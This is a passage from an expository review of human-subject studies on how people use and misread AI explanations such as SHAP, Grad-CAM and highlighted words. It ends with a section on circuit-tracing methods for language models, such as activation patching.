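Here d measures how different the example is from the new input x, and t is the time since the program received it. The constants α and λ set how quickly the weight falls with difference and with time, and the program discards an example when A drops below a threshold. The researchers added strategies that participants had described, such as summing the bars or looking only at the features with the largest scores. The program matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning models did. But it was fitted to data from people who saw five features at a time, so researchers would need new data before using it to predict how applicants would cope with forty.

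## Experiments in which people catch errors and make decisions

People can make better decisions by copying an accurate model, even if they don't understand it. If researchers compared loan officers who had the bank's model and its forty scores with officers who had neither, they might wrongly credit the scores with an improvement that came from copying. They therefore need a third group that sees the model's output, and ideally its confidence (its estimate of the chance that it is right), but no explanation.

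*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier studies of people working with a model that came with explanations. In all eight, the model alone did better than the people using it. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people copy the model more often would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues argue that explanations should instead help a person and a model do better together than either does alone.

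### Proxy tasks and real decisions

In a proxy task, people predict a model's output instead of making the decision that the model is supposed to help with. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether proxy tasks give the same results as real decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food and advice from a simulated AI on whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its advice came with either four plates it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

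In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people gave their own answer, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
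| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that the two explanations were equally informative and that people liked the plates better. In the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference, because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it but can decide about a plate of food without reading the explanation.

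Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people described their reasoning during the real task, eight preferred the plates, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants study the explanations more closely.

In this study, adding explanations to the AI's advice raised people's accuracy from 68% to 74%, compared with 46% without advice. But only 19 people saw advice alone, and the significance test seems to have treated each person's 24 answers as independent. Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments with the same main results. People with explanations still did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, and neither explanation was a list of scores.

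### Checking a network's labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some people also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw a map from a separate program that highlights whatever object stands out, so the map contained no information about the network. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs from the category the network chose. About half the participants judged photographs of many kinds of objects and animals, and the rest judged dog breeds.

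| What participants saw | Varied photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a map unrelated to the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made little difference. Showing people similar photographs gave the best results on the varied set, but it made them significantly worse at judging labels for dogs, as did Extremal Perturbation. About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, because the researchers had included many of the network's mistakes and had altered other photographs so that it would misclassify them. A person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group that judged dogs.

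Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on the mix of unaltered photographs the network would normally receive. On the varied set, a simple rule that accepts a label when the network's confidence is at least 55% would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score would be right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heat maps would score two to four points higher. The map unrelated to the network also produced a gain in this range, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object. On dogs, only people who saw similar photographs would do better than the equivalent rule, at 82.9% compared with 81.1%.

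Similar photographs can expose a mistake by giving people evidence about the right answer. When the network labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet, participants could see that lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that this bird lacked. Heat maps showed only which part of the image had mattered to the network, and this was often the main object whether or not the label was right. The advantage over Grad-CAM was larger among 11 machine-learning researchers, who scored 76.7% with similar photographs and 68.0% with Grad-CAM, though each group had only five or six people.

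None of the methods in the main study has additive completeness. The researchers tried integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study but dropped them, along with plain gradients, because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

Automatic scores did not predict well which maps would help people. Nguyen and colleagues used three common scores that measure how well a map picks out the labelled object, not how faithful the map is to the network. The scores' correlation with people's accuracy was at most 0.22 and mostly close to zero. This analysis covered only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so it doesn't show whether the scores predict how well people catch errors.

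*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with 950 online participants. In one task, people saw an explanation for a single label and said whether they believed the label was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and tried to choose the right one. The researchers hid the names of the labels so that people would have to use the explanations. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

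| Explanation | Believed correct labels | Believed wrong labels | Chose the right label from four when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every kind of explanation, people believed more than half of the wrong labels. When the network was wrong, they chose the right label from four only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. But the study can't show whether the explanations made people more willing to believe wrong labels, because it had no comparison group without explanations. People who saw neither names nor explanations would have had nothing to judge by.

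BagNet scores small regions of an image as evidence for each category, adds up the scores, and chooses the category with the highest total. Its maps show these scores, so participants only had to find the map with the most evidence to work out which of four labels BagNet had chosen. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. People often couldn't add up the scores by eye, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the four maps looked too similar.

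ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of a photograph with patches of training photographs, and the researchers had to simplify both models' explanations. ProtoTree makes as many as ten comparisons in a row, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so the main study asked about only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the displays hid how strongly each patch matched and grouped the patches by category, although many such models don't group them. These changes may partly explain the poor results.

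Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use.

### Looking for faulty models

Molnar thinks people debugging a model need complete attributions. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's labels, and maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One model worked properly, and the others had deliberate faults, such as wrong training labels or random weights in the top layer.

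Most of the faulty models mislabelled the dogs, and participants rejected them for that reason, rarely citing the maps. When the training labels were wrong, for example, the median ratings were 1 for both plain gradients and integrated gradients, and 2 for SmoothGrad.

A model that relied on the background of the photographs was harder to judge. A separate test without people had shown that maps for a model with this fault did highlight the background. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the working model and 2 for this one. With integrated gradients, the only one of the three methods with additive completeness, the median was 3 for both models.

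Every participant saw maps, so the study doesn't show how much the maps added to the labels alone. Adebayo and colleagues also note that participants might have relied more on the maps if they had known too little about dogs to judge the labels. Participants' hesitation over the background model suggests that people can notice something odd in an explanation without being sure it is a reason to reject the model.

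### Clinicians, students and fraud analysts

Doctors often know enough to recognise a bad reason for a diagnosis, so explanations might help them more than they help online workers. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

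Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw a model's predictions for six patients. The predictions for three patients came from a reasonably accurate model, and those for the other three came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map over the chest X-ray. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

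| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost by seeing the biased predictions. The 95% interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may not have helped. With the standard model, the intervals for the two groups overlap widely.

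The maps did show that the biased models were relying on irrelevant information, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. But to recognise the bias from a highlighted bone, a clinician had to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence saying that the model predicted pneumonia because of the patient's age might have been easier to challenge, but the study did not test one.

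*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map explaining it. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, the whole six-point gain would have seemed to come from the explanations.

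*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study gave clinicians only correct advice. In such a test, an explanation can improve accuracy just by being persuasive, even if it would persuade clinicians equally well to follow wrong advice.

A table of facts about a person is closer to the bank's case than a medical image is. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied how well people pick out false alarms among cases that a model has flagged. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates saw five facts about each person whom the model had predicted to earn more than $50,000, along with the model's confidence. They judged ten cases before and after seeing the SHAP scores. Their accuracy was 59% without the scores and 61% with them, and a further test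 ruled out a difference of 5 points or more. In another round of the same experiment, the scores made no meaningful difference to the mental effort people reported.

In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, saw 13 facts about each of a set of school pupils. The scores again made no significant difference to accuracy, but they affected people's reasoning. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. The scores may have failed to improve accuracy because they show why the model raised an alert, and false alarms have high-scoring features too. Most participants in both experiments were students, so professionals who review alerts every day might make better use of the scores.

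*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describe experiments in which professional fraud analysts reviewed transactions with explanations from LIME, TreeSHAP and another method for decision trees. The 2022 experiment also includes conditions in which analysts see only the transaction data, or the data and the model's score, so it can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. But each experiment had only three analysts, so one person's habits could easily look like an effect of the explanation.

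Interviews with analysts in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) suggest a reason to use longer lists. The analysts said that all the features could be about equally important when a transaction is legitimate. One suspicious detail may be enough to identify fraud, but clearing a transaction can require checking that nothing is wrong. The study therefore warns that analysts might find a drastically shortened list unnatural, though they might get used to it.

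### Accepting wrong advice

Overreliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. A complete list of scores could help prevent it by showing when a decision is close, because the scores for and against would nearly cancel out. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this idea with another income-prediction task. People guessed from eight facts whether someone earned more than $50,000, saw the model's prediction, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, while others saw a SHAP chart with a bar for each of the eight facts and one for the baseline.

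People who saw the confidence score switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was high. Those who saw the SHAP chart switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as did people who saw only the prediction. Readers of the chart could gauge the model's certainty by comparing the total lengths of the orange and blue bars, but a single number was easier to use. This comparison had only nine people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect of the chart.

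Showing people the model's confidence did not make the final decisions more accurate either. In the first and larger of Zhang and colleagues' two experiments, people were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. People also struggled with the cases that the model was unsure about, so they had no better answer when they distrusted it.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers and chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, to give the workers a better chance of improving on its answers. The model was right on 84% of beer and book reviews and 65% of questions from a law-school admission test. Participants received advice with a confidence score, and some also received an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually LIME highlighting of the words that supported the model's answer, and for the law-school questions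 it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's advice and confidence score, and 88% when the researchers added LIME highlighting. People and the model did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two.

These averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people caught more of the model's mistakes when they saw the explanation, possibly because those mistakes were obvious to most readers. The quality of the LIME highlighting can't fully explain the overall result, because highlighting that one of the researchers chose by hand did not significantly improve accuracy.

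The experiments also compared explanations that gave reasons only for the model's answer with explanations that gave reasons for the alternative too. In a pilot study, people who saw both sides were less likely to follow wrong advice, but did less well when the advice was right. In the main study, the difference in accuracy was not significant. The bank's one-sentence explanation is also one-sided, because it leaves out the steady income that counted in the applicant's favour. The full list includes the income, but these results give little reason to expect that a loan officer would make better decisions after reading the list.

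*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and suggests why explanations help in some tasks and not in others. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people didn't already have. Readers of a review don't need highlighting to see that "delicious" is a positive word. When people tried to detect deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. People may have learned what to look for, or they may have followed the model more often. Zhang and colleagues point out that in an earlier study of deception, explanations made people accept the model's answer more often, whether or not it was right.

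People may also rely on a model without becoming much more confident in their decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that advice from an AI slightly raised people's confidence, but found no evidence that explanations raised it further.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an AI's advice is worth the effort. They can accept the advice, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes as much work as doing the task, an explanation gives them no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was true of many earlier experiments. In a reading test, for example, understanding the AI's explanation could take about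 as much effort as reading the passage.

Five studies tested this account with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers in harder mazes but made no difference in easy ones. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced overreliance more, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder tasks.

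A shorter list could therefore reduce overreliance if it made a decision easier to check. But few decisions are like a route through a maze, which is much easier to check than to find. A loan officer can't confirm from forty scores, or from three, that an applicant will repay. The officer can check whether the new accounts really belong to the applicant, or whether the model used a fact that it should have ignored. A short list helps with these checks only if it includes the factor the officer needs to check.

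Designers can also make people think harder, for example by having them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such measures made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on correct advice. People in that study performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

People might learn with practice when to distrust a model, but only if they find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, lists ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Only four of them included explanations. One of those four used the same beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions as Bansal and colleagues, and told participants after every answer whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find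 out whether a borrower repays, and will never know whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

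## How people read and misread attribution displays

An explanation can fail to improve people's decisions because it lacks the information they need or because they misread it. Researchers can't tell which from task performance alone, so several teams have asked people what they think a display means. Many readers, including professional data scientists, could find the largest attribution scores but couldn't say what a score measured, and some drew conclusions that the scores didn't support.

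### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who work with models. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, such as missing values and duplicate categories. They then built these problems into an exercise using 1994 US census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven people from the company explored the data and the model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts can show the curves directly.

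In one of the planted faults, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. Programmers sometimes fill in missing values this way. The model's predictions jumped at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One saw it and accepted it, saying "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

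Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each person saw charts from one of the two tools, could consult a tutorial, and had to describe what the axes represented. The table shows how well they described the score axis.

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 1.9% |
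| Repeated the axis label | 23.4% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last row often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. Writing a definition is a hard test, and people who just repeated the label may have understood more than they wrote. Still, about half of these experienced users were wrong about what the numbers meant.

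The survey also tested whether people would notice a nonsensical explanation. For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Overall, about two-thirds of participants thought it was ready. One person with four years of experience saw the rearranged charts and reported no red flags, "as confirmed by the explanations".

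### Highlighted words

Highlighting seems harder to misread than a chart, because a darker word has a higher score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words highlighted in shades of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the shades at random so they could separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of the word itself.

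Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Among words with the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words fill a larger coloured area, and then fell. People also gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to strongly positive or negative words. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 because they didn't see why it would matter. A developer who reasoned this way could miss faults like the one LIME exposed in the newsgroup classifier, which relied on words that should not have mattered.

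Word length also affected ratings in a German version with 25 people and in an English version with 60 people, which used real scores from integrated gradients. The effect of emotional words appeared only in the first study. In these experiments no rating was right or wrong, so they show that irrelevant properties of a word changed how people read its score, but not how often people were mistaken.

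The study with 60 people also tested two corrections. One replaced the highlighting with a bar for each word, which removed the effect of word length because long words no longer had more colour. The other used ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words lighter and the underrated words darker. This correction removed the tendency of ratings to rise as people worked through the sentences, but it introduced a new distortion related to word length. Two words with the same score can also have different shades under this correction, which could mislead a careful reader. Most of the other effects remained with both corrections.

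Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the task with 100 workers and sentences from Wikipedia. If "New" has a high score and "York" a lower one, a reader may treat "New York" as one unit and overrate "York". When the scores were random, a darker word on the left raised the rating of a moderately coloured word if the two formed a common phrase. If the two were unrelated, the darker word made its neighbour seem less important by contrast. SHAP scores also produced both effects, but within phrases the influence came from the word on the right.

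Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words, though they did not test an alternative. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people group words into larger units before it computes the scores. In 64% of comparisons, participants rated explanations that other people had made with the tool as the most helpful. This is evidence that people like sensible units, but it does not show that they read the scores more accurately.

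The bank's list would avoid the problem of word length if it used bars or numbers. But an applicant might still discount a score that seemed unreasonable, such as one for their postcode.

### Three common mistakes

The most direct risk for a refused applicant is reading a feature's score as the effect of changing that feature. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could use a SHAP chart to find the features that mattered most and say whether each had helped or hurt. But four also used the scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. One reasoned that three features had counted against the applicant, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". But a feature can count against an applicant because its value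 is too high, and the chart's Shapley values don't measure the effect of changing a feature.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 200 adults in the UK, found that people can make this kind of mistake with high confidence. Participants saw a bar chart of how important each feature was to a model that predicted disease. When asked about what the chart showed, 68% answered correctly. Fewer than 39% recognised when a question could not be answered from the chart, such as whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk. Those who wrongly drew an answer from the chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

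Readers can also mistake a feature's score for a real-world cause. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study wrote that the model was correct to treat widowed people as more likely to have high incomes, because they are more likely to inherit assets. The chart showed only how the model used marital status, and the participant added the explanation about inheritance. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that this mistake is easy to make because feature scores look like statements about causes.

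This mistake may also affect decisions. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied counsellors who used an algorithm, some of whom also saw SHAP explanations. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature whose role conflicted with their beliefs. The researchers think the conflict drew attention to that feature and away from others that mattered.

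A third mistake is to treat the explanation as evidence that the model is right. A participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey, looking at the rearranged charts, noted that the person had a college education, a full-time job and a spouse, which "indicates high income which makes actual sense". This reasoning was plausible, but it didn't show that the prediction was accurate, and the charts misrepresented the model.

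Shorter explanations can cause similar problems. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi also showed their nine participants the smallest set of changes that would have produced a better result. Seven assumed that the changed features had mattered most in the original decision. The bank's one-sentence explanation could likewise lead the applicant to believe paying down the cards would be enough. None of these studies compared long and short lists of scores, so they don't show which length people misread more often.

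### Training and redesigned charts

Teaching people how to read the display might not be enough to prevent these mistakes. Kaur and colleagues' participants had a tutorial, yet few could describe the scores. Those with more experience of machine learning answered more questions about the charts correctly and were less willing to put the model into use. But experience did not always predict how well people read the charts. One participant who worried about the jump in the late thirties had worked with machine learning for only two months.

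Studying the tutorial carefully may help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), people who spent longer on the tutorial for an explanation tool tended to answer more accurately. However, careful people may both study for longer and give better answers. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tests training better because it includes an untrained group. Tutorials based on a model raised people's accuracy at spotting deceptive text to about 60%, and the different tutorials worked about equally well. However, they taught people patterns to look for in the text rather than what a score means.

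Redesigned charts have had mixed results, especially when they try to show how features work together. *FINCH* (2025) tested a display of these interactions on people with a lot of experience in machine learning. The participants understood how the chart built up from one feature to several, but all struggled with the part that showed the interactions. Three eventually felt they understood it. In *XALIGN* (2026), participants could see which features mattered but found it harder to work out why the model had made a particular prediction. They suggested adding a plain-language summary.

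### Written and conversational explanations

Other readers have asked for text too. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who assessed explanations for customers found SHAP charts confusing, and one said that they usually understood written text better. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a program that uses one of OpenAI's GPT models to explain a SHAP chart in words, based on descriptions of the features and the intended reader. A preliminary user study suggested that the chart and text together could be easier to use, but it mainly measured whether people felt they understood.

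*NEURON* (2026) compares SHAP scores with text that a language model wrote about them for clinicians. The SHAP scores had almost perfect additive completeness but scored only 0.27 for "sensemaking", compared with 0.79 for the text. The text covered features that accounted for 94% of the total attribution, so it left out little. The ratings don't measure whether clinicians would draw the right conclusions from the text.

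In a conversation, readers could ask about whatever the text left out. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications, each with 11 features. Participants decided on their own, saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and then decided again. One group saw only the advice. The others could also get five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, from a dashboard, a scripted chat or a chat that used GPT-4.

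The groups' average accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 67%, did not differ significantly. But people with explanations were more likely to abandon correct answers. When they had been right and the model was wrong, people who saw only the advice kept their answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the GPT-4 chat. Fluent answers may have made the model's advice more persuasive even when it was wrong.

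The scripted chats did not significantly improve understanding over the dashboard. People with the GPT-4 chat did worst on the objective measure, although they spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for people with the dashboard. That measure compared the three features people said had influenced their own decision with the features that had the largest SHAP scores, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would score badly.

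A chatbot may work better if it corrects misreadings directly. Xuan and colleagues found in interviews that a dashboard with several kinds of explanation didn't reliably correct people's mistakes. Some people took agreement between two displays as confirmation of their original misreading. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct them either. The researchers therefore built one that first tells people when and why the display can't answer their question, then offers an explanation that can.

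An online experiment tested this with 316 people, about half of whom saw SHAP scores for six features. Participants practised on two applicants, then answered questions without the chatbot about two new ones. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers among people who saw SHAP scores.

| Help during practice | Questions the scores could answer | Questions they could not answer |
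|---|---|---|
| A short note about the scores | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits and offered another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

This is the strongest evidence that better presentation can reduce misreading. People had not just learned to always answer "cannot tell", because that would have lowered their scores on the questions the display could answer. But they had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each practice applicant, which an applicant with a letter from the bank might not do. The test also followed immediately, and even the best group got about a third of the harder questions wrong.

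Participants typed questions into the chatbots, and 77.5% of those questions asked for information that their display could not show. Among people with SHAP scores, the most common such question was what the applicant could change to get a better result, and adding rows to the bank's list would not answer it.

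## Tracing the causes of a language model's answer

Researchers who want to know why a language model gave an answer often examine the components inside the model as well as the words of the prompt. A full account of one word of output can contain millions of links between components, compared with forty scores for the bank's model. The readers are specialists who can spend hours on one explanation and run experiments to check it, so Molnar's case for complete lists in debugging should apply to them more than to most people. Yet they discard most of the factors before they try to read the result.

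Most language models consist mainly of attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that describing parts of a model's activity in isolation isn't enough to explain its behaviour, because many behaviours depend on how components interact. Researchers therefore look for circuits, groups of connected components that produce a behaviour together.

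### Activation patching and attribution patching

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To find out how much one component contributed, a researcher can run the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and record the component's activity. They then rerun the Dallas sentence with the recorded activity in place of the original and measure how the score for "Austin" changes. This is activation patching:

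effect = M(a′) − M(a)

Here M is the score for "Austin", a is the component's activity on the Dallas sentence, and a′ is its activity on the Oakland sentence, which serves as the baseline. A component that responds only to the word "capital" will show little effect, because that word is in both sentences.

Each component needs its own run of the model, which becomes expensive when there are many thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

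estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Attribution patching multiplies the change in activity by the slope of the score on the Dallas sentence. Gradient times input does much the same for input features, and both methods have trouble with saturation. *AtP\** (2024) found that saturation can hide important components. When an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one word, a tiny change has almost no effect, although a full swap could redirect the head to another word. The paper's improved method recalculates the attention exactly and uses slopes only for the later steps.

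The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with exact measurements of the effects of links between components. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. In a robot-control model tested in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.09 and not statistically significant. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

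*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to curvature. If the score is M(a) = a² and the swap raises a from 1 to 3, the score rises by 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of only 4. The paper's correction adds a second-order term, which supplies the missing 4 in this example. In real models, the correction reduces the error but does not eliminate it. The error may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of it in a test on the language model GPT-2, so measuring a few components exactly can remove much of the error.

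### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Even exact patching can miss components that back each other up. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". The model scores the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the scores is 3.56.

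The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. When they disabled all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(M) be the average score difference for the whole model, and let F(C) be the average score difference when the researchers leave only the circuit C working and replace the activity of everything else they studied with an average.

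| Criterion | Requirement | Result for the 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | 0.46 apart, so the circuit keeps 87% of the difference |
| Completeness | F(C without K) is close to F(M without K), for every set K of components in C | Up to 3.09 apart |
| Minimality | For every component v in C, there is a set K such that removing v from "C without K" changes F substantially | Changes of at least 1% of F(M) |

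Here, a circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after the same parts are disabled in both, whether or not any scores add up. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A list that names only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because disabling that circuit leaves nothing on the list that works, while the model can still do the task with the other.

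A complete list would include the second circuit, but a simple test of minimality would remove it, because disabling any one component makes no difference while the other circuit works. Wang and colleagues avoid this contradiction by requiring only that a component matters once some others have been disabled. Both circuits can then stay, but the list is twice as long as needed to reproduce the behaviour. A developer who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know about both circuits, though a reader who only wants to know what produced the answer may not.

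A shorter circuit can even look more faithful. Wang and colleagues tested one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, and its score difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. Random tests easily showed that it was incomplete. The 26-head circuit passed those tests, but checking every subset of its heads would take about 67 million comparisons. The researchers instead searched for the most damaging subsets and found the gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the original score difference, so their detailed list still missed something important about how the model compensates for damage.

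### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one answer, rather than how it performs a whole task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the AI company Anthropic makes these graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

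A list of neurons would be hard to read because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement model, which imitates the layers of neurons using a much larger set of units called features. Training keeps most features inactive at any moment, and many respond to a single recognisable concept each, such as Texas. The largest replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average word or word fragment.

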